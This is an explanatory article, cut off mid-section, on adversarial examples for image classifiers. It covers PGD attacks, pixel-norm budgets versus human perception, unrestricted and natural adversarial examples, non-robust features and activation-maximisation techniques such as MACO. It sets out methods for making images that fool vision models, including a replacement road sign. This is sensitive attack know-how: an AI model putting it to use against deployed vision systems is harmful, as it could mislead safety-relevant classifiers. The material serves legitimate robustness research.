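# Natural-looking adversarial examples in computer vision

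## What makes an adversarial example look natural?

An adversarial example is an input that people would label correctly but that someone has made or selected to cause a model to err. In computer vision, the best-known kind is a photograph with faint pixel noise added. The photograph looks unchanged to people, but the model labels it incorrectly. A natural-looking adversarial example has the same effect through changes that resemble ordinary image content. An attacker may repaint a wall in the background, add fog, change the typeface on a road sign, or use a generative model to produce the whole scene.

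Researchers use "natural" for several properties of adversarial examples, and an image can have one without the others. The differences are easiest to see by comparison with older, noise-based attacks.

### From pixels to a wrong label

An image classifier is a function that maps an image's pixel values to one score per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, each between 0 and 1. During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss.

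An attack changes the image to increase the loss and leaves the model's parameters fixed. It mainly uses the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the image's 150,528 pixel values increases. Backpropagation, which is also used for training, computes the whole gradient in one pass.

Work on small changes to images starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who searched in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, to classify a set of unrelated photographs as "ostrich", with changes that were hard to see even side by side. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by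 the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. They explain that if a score is roughly a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by about εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. In one equation:

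$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss and α the step size. The set S contains the perturbations the attacker may use, where a perturbation is the difference between the original and the altered image. Π is projection, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. If no value may change by more than 8/255, projection clips any value that has moved too far back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might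 exist.

PGD uses the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Attackers who lack full knowledge commonly use a transfer attack, in which they run PGD on their own model (the surrogate) and submit the resulting image to the model they want to fool (the victim). Szegedy and colleagues found that 20.3% of the digits they altered to fool a network with 200-unit layers also fooled one with 100-unit layers, while larger random noise never did. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The most robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes,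 kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transferred images.

### Pixel distance and appearance

The set S in the PGD equation usually comes from a norm, a measure of the size of a perturbation δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the overall length, √(Σδᵢ²), and L0 counts how many values changed. An attack is norm-bounded if it must keep such a number below a fixed budget ε. If the budget keeps the altered image close enough to a labelled original, researchers can assume that the label still holds without asking people to check it.

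It also serves as a stand-in for what people can see, but it does this badly. On the same 224 by 224 colour image, a PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can produce a perturbation with an L2 length of at most √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 gives an L2 length of √150,528 × 0.1, or about 38.8 (a little less if some pixels are already near white). This change is more than three times as large by either norm, yet it looks like a slightly longer exposure. Turning a black patch of 7 by 7 pixels white gives about the same L2 length as the largest PGD perturbation, but the white patch is easy to see.

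| Change to the image | L-infinity | L2 | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD noise, every value moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | At most a faint grain |
| Black 7 × 7 patch turned white | 1.0 | 12.1 | A small white square |
| Whole image brightened by 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.8 | A brighter photograph |

Brightening need not fool any classifier, so the last row is not in itself an attack, but it shows that an L2 budget tight enough to exclude the white square also excludes a change that nobody would mind. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of shifting an image by one pixel, which looks subtle to people but for most images is a large perturbation in any such norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) describes the converse, where removing a few important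 edges can change what people perceive even though the distance from the original image is small.

A small-norm change to an image can change its correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes small-norm changes to handwritten digits, designed to make people read a different digit while the model's output stayed the same. On the digits where this succeeded, models trained to withstand norm-bounded attacks matched human labels less often than other models did, because they had become insensitive to changes that alter the correct label.

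Experiments with viewers support this. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural test in which no pixel norm matched people's judgement of when two images become just noticeably different. The 3-norm came closest, but with a lot of scatter. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people chose between an original image and its altered version, and a score of 0.5 means they had no preference. Ordinary iterated noise scored 0.497 at its usual small size and 0.332 when its average L-infinity size was raised to about 0.35. Scores for attacks that altered colour or texture fell by only 0.03 or 0.04 as their perturbations grew.

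In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested whether a distance measure called LPIPS matches human perception better than L2 and L-infinity do. LPIPS compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network. They showed people an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, average LPIPS distance correlated strongly (0.94) with the share of "different" answers, whereas L2 and L-infinity gave very different distances to attacks that people found about equally visible. The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about any single image. LPIPS also measures only how visible a change is, so it does not account for images whose changes are visible but harmless.

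### Dropping the norm limit

Two groups dropped the norm limit in 2018, and both used the name "unrestricted adversarial examples". Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used road signs to argue for the change. An attacker who relies on perturbations puts stickers on an existing stop sign. A more ambitious attacker replaces it with a new sign made to fool the classifier. The new sign's lettering and size may differ from the old one's as long as drivers still read it as a stop sign, so its distance from the old sign doesn't matter. They generated images from scratch and paid crowd workers to label them, because there was no nearby original to take the label from.

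Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest instead. Defenders would submit a model that classifies images as birds or bicycles and may abstain when unsure. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any image. An attack would win if every human judge agreed that the image clearly showed one of the two, but the model confidently chose the other. To prevent models from always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a set of clean images. The main prize would go to the first defence to last 90 days. A warm-up round used fixed attacks, including rotations and shifts.

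Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, extended the idea of unrestricted attacks to ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) motivates such attacks by noting that small perturbations failed increasingly often as defences improved, especially when the attack had to transfer to other models. It also stresses that "unrestricted" refers only to distance from the original image, and that the new image must keep the original's meaning.

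### The formal definitions

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, a paper on generating adversarial images with a diffusion model (one that makes images by removing noise step by step), set out three sets. Let f be the classifier, 𝓘_U all images it accepts and 𝓘_N the natural images among them. Let 𝒪 be an oracle, an idealised person who always gives the right label. Then the unrestricted, norm-bounded and naturally occurring adversarial examples are, in that order:

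$$\mathcal{A}_U = \{x \in \mathcal{I}_U : f(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

$$\mathcal{A}_C = \{x+\delta \in \mathcal{I}_U : x \in \mathcal{I}_N,\ \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,\ f(x+\delta) \neq \mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\}$$

$$\mathcal{A}_N = \{x \in \mathcal{I}_N : f(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

Collins and colleagues call the three sets "unconstrained" (𝒜_U), "constrained" (𝒜_C) and "natural" (𝒜_N). 𝒜_N lies inside 𝒜_C, which lies inside 𝒜_U. A misread photograph counts as norm-bounded because its perturbation is zero, which is within any budget. This is more a result of the notation than a discovery. Song and colleagues required the classifier to be right about the original image, so a misread photograph does not qualify as a perturbation-based example just because it is identical to itself.

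Nothing in 𝒜_U concerns appearance. Any misclassified input belongs to it, a badly faked one included. Song and colleagues closed the gap by admitting only images that look realistic to people, without specifying how realistic. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on human viewers, made that requirement measurable. They start from an original x with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right, and an altered version x′ whose alteration no pixel norm limits. Three conditions make x′ an unrestricted adversarial example:

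1. Preserved meaning: the label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
2. Attack success: the model's label for x′ differs from that human label.
3. Imperceptibility within a tolerance: when people rate how modified an image looks, the average ratings for altered and original images differ by no more than Δ.

Fazlija and colleagues use a rating scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real") and set Δ at 0.2. None of the six attacks they tested came within that margin. The third condition compares altered images with the collection the originals came from, so an altered image may be as grainy or badly lit as its source. A drawback of the definition is that it requires an original, which excludes images generated from scratch, the kind for which Song and colleagues introduced the term.

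### Three senses of "natural"

*Viewers don't notice the change.* Gilmer and colleagues call this an indistinguishable perturbation, and the same-or-different test of Laidlaw and colleagues directly measures whether people notice it. PGD noise with a small enough budget meets this criterion. But it changes nearly every pixel value, so the image isn't natural in the strictest sense, which requires an unaltered picture.

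*The change is visible but plausible.* The replacement stop sign is an example. Anyone who compared it with the old sign would see different lettering, so it isn't natural in the first sense, but a driver seeing it for the first time would have no reason to object. Gilmer and colleagues call such input non-suspicious, meaning that it only has to appear real to a person. Tests for this sense should show viewers the altered image alone, as SCOOTER does, because a side-by-side comparison penalises a change that was never meant to be hidden.

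A naturally occurring adversarial example is an unmodified photograph that a model misclassifies. Collins and colleagues describe a model that associates sharks with open water and so may misclassify a shark lying on sand. Such a photograph can still look staged. Viewers who know that some pictures are fake also begin to doubt the real ones. Even ordinary unmodified photographs, which the SCOOTER team had screened for visible editing, received average ratings of only about 0.59 to 1.03 on the scale that ends at +2.

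The phrase "natural adversarial examples" most often means this last kind. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that process images together with text, uses it for ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs. Even this audit uses "natural" loosely, since its broader category of "natural adversarial scenarios" also includes photographs with the wrong class name printed across them, a change that is neither hidden nor especially plausible.

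Preserved meaning is separate from all three senses. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops or reframes the video to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers can see the alteration but do not care, because they can still watch the fight. A person in disguise who walks past both a face-recognition camera and a guard has to look like an ordinary visitor but need not resemble any particular photograph. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need strict indistinguishability and could not find a convincing one. *SoK* (2024), a later survey, observes that research began with indistinguishable and content-preserving changes and has only recently extended to inputs that merely have to avoid suspicion or carry required content.

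## Why do ordinary adversarial perturbations look like noise?

When amplified enough to be visible, a PGD perturbation usually looks like television static. The pattern comes from the input gradient, which PGD follows at every step. In a standard classifier, meaning one trained only to label ordinary images correctly, the gradient changes sharply from one pixel to the next. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) sets out two competing explanations, and there is evidence for both. These sharp changes may accurately reflect what the network responds to, or they may be meaningless local variation that arises because the network's score function consists of many linear pieces with abruptly different slopes.

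### Fine detail in the gradient

A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shading and high frequencies carry fine detail. In natural photographs, power (the squared strength of a pattern) falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that the perturbations that fool a normally trained model spread evenly across frequencies, as random pixel noise does, so their power relative to the photograph's rises about a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in frequency. People recognise images mostly by their low frequencies, while models can use both ranges, according to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023).

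Part of the fine detail comes from how networks are built. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced it to layers that shrink the image, especially max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value and zero to its neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly and produces much less of this pattern. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the gradient's high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step. A similar trend appeared in an untrained copy, so learning cannot be the whole cause. Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how a small change in the image would affect the model's output. The predictions were nearly as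 good as with the full gradient, so some of the visible grain has little effect on the output.

Convolution, which slides small filters across an image, adds to the bias. A filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) proved for linear networks that narrower filters push the learned weights towards high frequencies. They also added a class-specific signal to the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images. The deeper of their two small-filter networks used this signal to reach 98.5% accuracy, while the matching network with image-wide filters reached 41.0%. Vision transformers, which don't use these convolutions, had lower-frequency perturbations but were still vulnerable to attack.

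The high-frequency pattern is not universal, though. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, called it a misconception that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise, and found large differences between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-derived data. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, did most of their damage at low frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues found no high-frequency bias on handwritten digits, where fine detail carries no useful information. So the training data must matter as well as the architecture.

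### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that classifiers use them because training rewards any predictive signal. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the first condition below holds for some ρ > 0, and robustly useful if the second holds for some γ > 0:

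$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The infimum corresponds to the worst perturbation δ in the permitted set Δ(x). A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its prediction.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. To make a "robust" set, they started from a random image for each training image and changed it until the two produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the changed image the training image's label. If the procedure worked, only features that the adversarially trained network used would still predict the labels. They then trained a new network on this set in the standard way. As a control, they repeated the procedure using activations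 from a standard network.

| Training method and data | Accuracy on clean images | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data thus gave a standard training procedure a good deal of robustness, though far less than adversarial training gave.

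The other experiment kept the non-robust features and made the visible ones useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to push each image towards a different class, with an L2 budget of 0.5, and then labelled it as that class. To people, the whole training set looked mislabelled. When the target classes were random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class was relabelled as the next one on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". The visible features now predicted the wrong class, but the new network's answers matched the true labels for 43.7% of test images and the shifted labels for only 16.2%.

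This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If separately trained networks pick up the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will often reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set and found that those that learned more from it were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the original network.

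A non-robust feature can be a sum of many weak patterns. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) examined linear features for telling trucks from frogs and found that the high-frequency ones were individually less useful and less robust, but that many of them added together formed a useful non-robust feature. Such a sum would have no outline for a viewer to recognise. Goh also showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one satisfies the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, so the definition is broader than the idea behind it.

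### Replies and later tests

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill* in 2019, Goh asked whether PGD had introduced traces of ordinary visible features into the relabelled images. A linear model restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-label set. When trained on the shifted set, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so the shifted set is the better evidence.

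Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, relabelled the training images with its predictions and kept only the 18,768 images it had mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the true test set. Wallace explains this result as distillation, in which the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them.

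Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. They fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a fresh network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. A network trained on the altered images with shifted labels scored 2.5% on the true labels, compared with 23.7% for PGD images. This shows that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. It also counts against distillation as a full explanation, because these labels also matched a trained network's predictions, yet training on them did not help a network learn the true classes. However, the network trained on Nakkiran's PGD images, made with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, scored higher on the shifted labels (40.4%) than on the true ones, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. The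 preference for non-robust features evidently depends on the attack settings.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that such bugs exist. They said they had claimed only that useful non-robust features also exist and account for part of the vulnerability, a narrower claim that has held up well.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compared how far a perturbation moved the copies' average output with the difference between clean images of the two classes. A perturbation that barely affected the copies counted as a bug. Many successful weak attacks on standard networks were bugs, while stronger ones mostly used features that the copies shared. Ordinary PGD examples kept their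 wrong label 95% of the time after random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, whereas perturbations built not to transfer reverted to the correct label 86% of the time. Standard training on the robust dataset gave only 2.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training, and Crawford and colleagues found that the dataset still contained non-robust features.

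Non-robust features may also cause errors without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test photographs on which robust models do better than standard models, and attributes the difference to misleading non-robust features.

### Gradients that people can recognise

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can find nearby, which discourages reliance on non-robust features. The gradient towards "dog", which looks like static in a standard network, begins to show ears, muzzles or fur in an adversarially trained one. Following it step by step can produce a crude picture of a dog. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. They also appear in models made robust by averaging predictions over random noise.

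Standard training largely doesn't determine what a classifier's gradients look like. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites an earlier result that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training removes this freedom because its loss depends on the gradients, but that doesn't explain why the new gradients should resemble objects.

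The leading explanation, from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, starts from the idea that natural images occupy a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along it turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it adds static. A very small change u shifts a class score by about ∇f·u. For small random noise, the model's sensitivity to the off-manifold part of the noise, as a share of its total sensitivity, is therefore

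$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(\nabla f\cdot u_{\text{off}})^2}{\mathbb{E}(\nabla f\cdot u)^2} = \frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

Srinivas and colleagues proved that, in the limit of small noise, a model is robust to off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. They also proved that the gradients of an ideal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class, lie along the part of the manifold that distinguishes the classes.

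Srinivas and colleagues argue that adversarial training should produce models of this kind, though they did not prove it. They reason that insensitivity off the manifold does not reduce accuracy on real images, whereas insensitivity along it does. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, stronger robust training first reduced off-manifold sensitivity and left on-manifold sensitivity roughly unchanged. Past a certain point both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients were most aligned at intermediate strengths, but this part of the evidence relies on a proxy for human judgement, because alignment was measured by LPIPS similarity to the gradients of a diffusion model. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier proved a related result, that robust training on two bell-shaped clouds of data can bring the gradient closer to the line joining the class centres. Experiments are needed to show whether this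 also holds for photographs.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a standard CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. By the paper's measure, the resulting images varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied substantially in about 10. Some of this spread presumably comes from the random starting images. If a class region fills nearly the whole space, almost any image lies close to it, and an attack can reach it without adding anything recognisable. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust. The generated images began to match human perception only for the lowest-dimensional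 classes in the most robust networks.

### Errors in random noise

A rival account needs no hidden features. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that if a model makes even occasional mistakes on randomly noisy images, it must also have mistakes very close to the clean ones. For a linear model the relationship is exact. If random noise of standard deviation σ per pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the L2 distance to the nearest error is

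$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies about 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. Random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions that hardly matter, while an attack puts all of it into the one that does.

Neural networks are not linear, but most of the distances Ford and colleagues found with PGD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to this prediction. The prediction can be far off for a single image. For one ImageNet photograph, the formula gave 0.246 and a targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong label found one at 0.024. For any model with μ below one half, a theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, but it does not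 cover the clean original. One adversarially trained digit classifier did not fit the wider pattern, because it had become robust to small perturbations without improving in random noise.

The two accounts are compatible. Ford and colleagues explain how close errors should be to an image, but their formula doesn't depend on what the perturbation looks like, and it doesn't explain why a network can learn true labels from perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the accounts are linked because random noise damages non-robust features more than robust ones.

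### Two ways to get visible structure

An attacker can make perturbations that show recognisable content instead of noise by computing them on an adversarially trained network, whose gradients contain visible class features. These perturbations usually must be larger to succeed.

The alternative is to keep the standard model and restrict the search, for example to smooth changes, colour shifts or images that a generative model can produce. This need not make the attack less successful. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* concludes that removing high frequencies from the input does not make a model robust, and that a search confined to low frequencies should find errors easily. But the structure that a restricted search produces is weaker evidence about the model. Ilyas and colleagues warn that constraints added to make explanations readable hide features that the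 model uses. If a constrained attack adds feathers to a dog and the label changes to "bird", the model responds to those feathers, but it may normally rely just as much on patterns that the constraint ruled out.

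## How does activation maximisation give a perturbation recognisable features?

Activation maximisation changes an input by gradient ascent so that a chosen part of a network responds as strongly as possible. Researchers mainly use it to see what a network has learned. For example, they raise the score for "ladybird" step by step and look at the resulting image. If the starting image is a photograph of something else, the same procedure is a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label. Without constraints, it tends to produce static in both cases, so researchers had to restrict the search to get recognisable pictures. An attacker can use the same restrictions to make a perturbation that contains recognisable features.

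### One ascent, two starting points

Let f_t(x) be the activation of unit t when the network receives image x. The unit can be a neuron inside the network or a logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) set out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, the objective and the update rule are

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x f_t(x) \qquad\qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x f_t(x)$$

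where η is the step size. A small step raises the activation by about η‖∇f_t‖², which is never negative, so the ascent continues until the gradient vanishes. It may stop at a local maximum.

To turn this into an attack, let t be the logit of a wrong class, start from a photograph and, if the perturbation has to stay small, project the image back into the permitted set after each step:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{x_{\text{orig}}+\mathcal{S}}\big(x + \alpha\,\nabla_x f_t(x)\big)$$

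This method is PGD, except that it raises a chosen class score instead of the loss on the correct label, and uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. Removing the projection and starting from random noise instead of a photograph turns it into activation maximisation.

An attacker could also maximise the probability of the target class, $e^{f_t}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, but this can rise without any new evidence for the target. Suppose the target's logit stays at 5 while its only serious rival's falls from 8 to 2. The target's probability rises from about 5% to about 95%, although nothing resembling the target has appeared. The attack succeeds without giving the perturbation recognisable features. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports better-looking images from maximising logits, but notes that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise.

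### Four pixels

Olah and colleagues found that unconstrained gradient ascent fills an image with high-frequency patterns, even with a carefully tuned step size. Some of what the neuron really detects eventually appears, but the noise dominates. A row of four pixels can show how the usual remedies work.

Suppose the gradient for the four pixels is (3, −1, 3, −1). It is the sum of a coarse part, (1, 1, 1, 1), which brightens the whole row, and a fine part, (2, −2, 2, −2), which alternates from pixel to pixel. A plain step therefore adds twice as much alternating pattern as overall brightness. PGD's sign step would be (1, −1, 1, −1), which has no coarse part. This fits Olah and colleagues' observation that steepest ascent increases high frequencies when the L-infinity norm measures distance.

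*Total variation* penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. In one dimension, it is the sum of |x_{i+1} − x_i|. If the row starts out uniform, the coarse part of the step adds nothing to the penalty, while the fine part creates three differences of 4 and adds 12. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress genuine edges, because they don't distinguish the outline of a wing from static.

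*Random shifts* require the image to keep its effect when it moves slightly, so the ascent follows the gradient averaged over many shifted copies. If the network responds linearly and the row of pixels wraps around at its ends, a shift of one pixel turns the gradient (3, −1, 3, −1) into (−1, 3, −1, 3). The two average to (1, 1, 1, 1), which removes the fine pattern, but patterns much larger than the shift mostly survive. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rescaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then shifted them again.

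A third remedy leaves the objective alone and changes the variables. Give each pixel its own value pᵢ as before, but add one coarse variable c that all four share, so that xᵢ = pᵢ + c. The gradient for c is the sum of the four pixel gradients, 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4. A step of size one now changes the row by

$$(3,-1,3,-1) + (4,4,4,4) = (7,3,7,3) = (5,5,5,5) + (2,-2,2,-2)$$

The coarse part has grown from 1 to 5, and the fine part is still 2. The ascent now mostly brightens the row, although the network, its gradient and the set of possible images have not changed.

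Olah and colleagues call such a change of variables preconditioning. It changes the direction of steepest ascent and how fast the ascent moves in each direction, but not which images score highest. A fine pattern will still form eventually if the gradient keeps pushing towards it. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the ascent or also leads it to different local maxima.

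Their own version uses the Fourier transform. The image is $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$, where z holds one complex number for each wave pattern and is adjusted by the ascent, and w holds fixed weights that are larger for low frequencies. The weights act twice, once when the gradient passes back from the pixels to z and once when the change in z passes forward to the pixels, so each frequency moves w² times as far as it would without them. In photographs, the strength of wave patterns falls roughly as 1/f. If w does the same, a pattern ten times finer moves a hundredth as far.

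The weights are essential because a Fourier transform without them only describes the same pixels in different coordinates, and plain gradient ascent then takes the same steps apart from their overall size. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form with suppressing high-frequency artefacts, but the published algorithm for their visualisations has no weights. The random shifts, scaling and rotation in the same algorithm are more likely to be what suppresses the artefacts.

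### Fixing the magnitudes

Fourier weights work less well on large modern networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used these weights to maximise each of a vision transformer's 1,000 ImageNet class scores and found that the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. Their alternative, MACO, replaces the preference for low frequencies with a hard constraint.

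Each wave pattern in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Experiments on human vision suggest that people rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. MACO sets every magnitude r to its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases φ:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\, f_t\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)$$

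Here τ adds random noise and then takes a random crop, the only two transformations that MACO needs. The usual static can't appear, because the image cannot hold more fine detail than an average photograph. However, an image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like clouds, so any objects have to come from the ascent.

Fel and colleagues made 500 images for each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers, which assigned the intended class to 48–97% of the MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, and to 20–64% of the images made with Fourier weights. MACO images therefore contain more features that separately trained networks share. Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's parts one after another on one transformer. In the table below, FID measures the distance between the generated images and real photographs in another network's activations, and lower is better.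 The mask fades out regions that the optimisation barely changed.

| Method | FID | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO without the mask | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO without the mask or crops | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO without the mask, crops or noise | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier weights | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier weights without random transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

With either method, removing the random transformations lets the ascent reach a much higher logit but makes the images less like photographs. An attacker who wants recognisable features will usually have to accept a lower logit.

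Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict the network's responses. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy the network would score higher for a given class. Some participants had first seen MACO images made for that class, some had seen Fourier images, and a control group had seen neither. The MACO group chose correctly more often than the Fourier group, which did no better than the control group. This is good evidence that MACO images show people something about what the network responds to, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone would mistake the images for photographs.

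All these images started from scratch. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) instead starts the ascent from a photograph. It tests both methods on InceptionV1, an older image network, and for MACO it fixes the magnitudes at the photograph's values. Both methods produced visible and meaningful changes, but MACO's were slightly noisier and had less contrast. The paper suggests that fixing the magnitudes is too tight a constraint in this setting, which seems plausible because adding an object to a picture would normally change its magnitudes.

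### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, extend the idea of a shared coarse variable to a whole image. They build it as a sum of components at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{224} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

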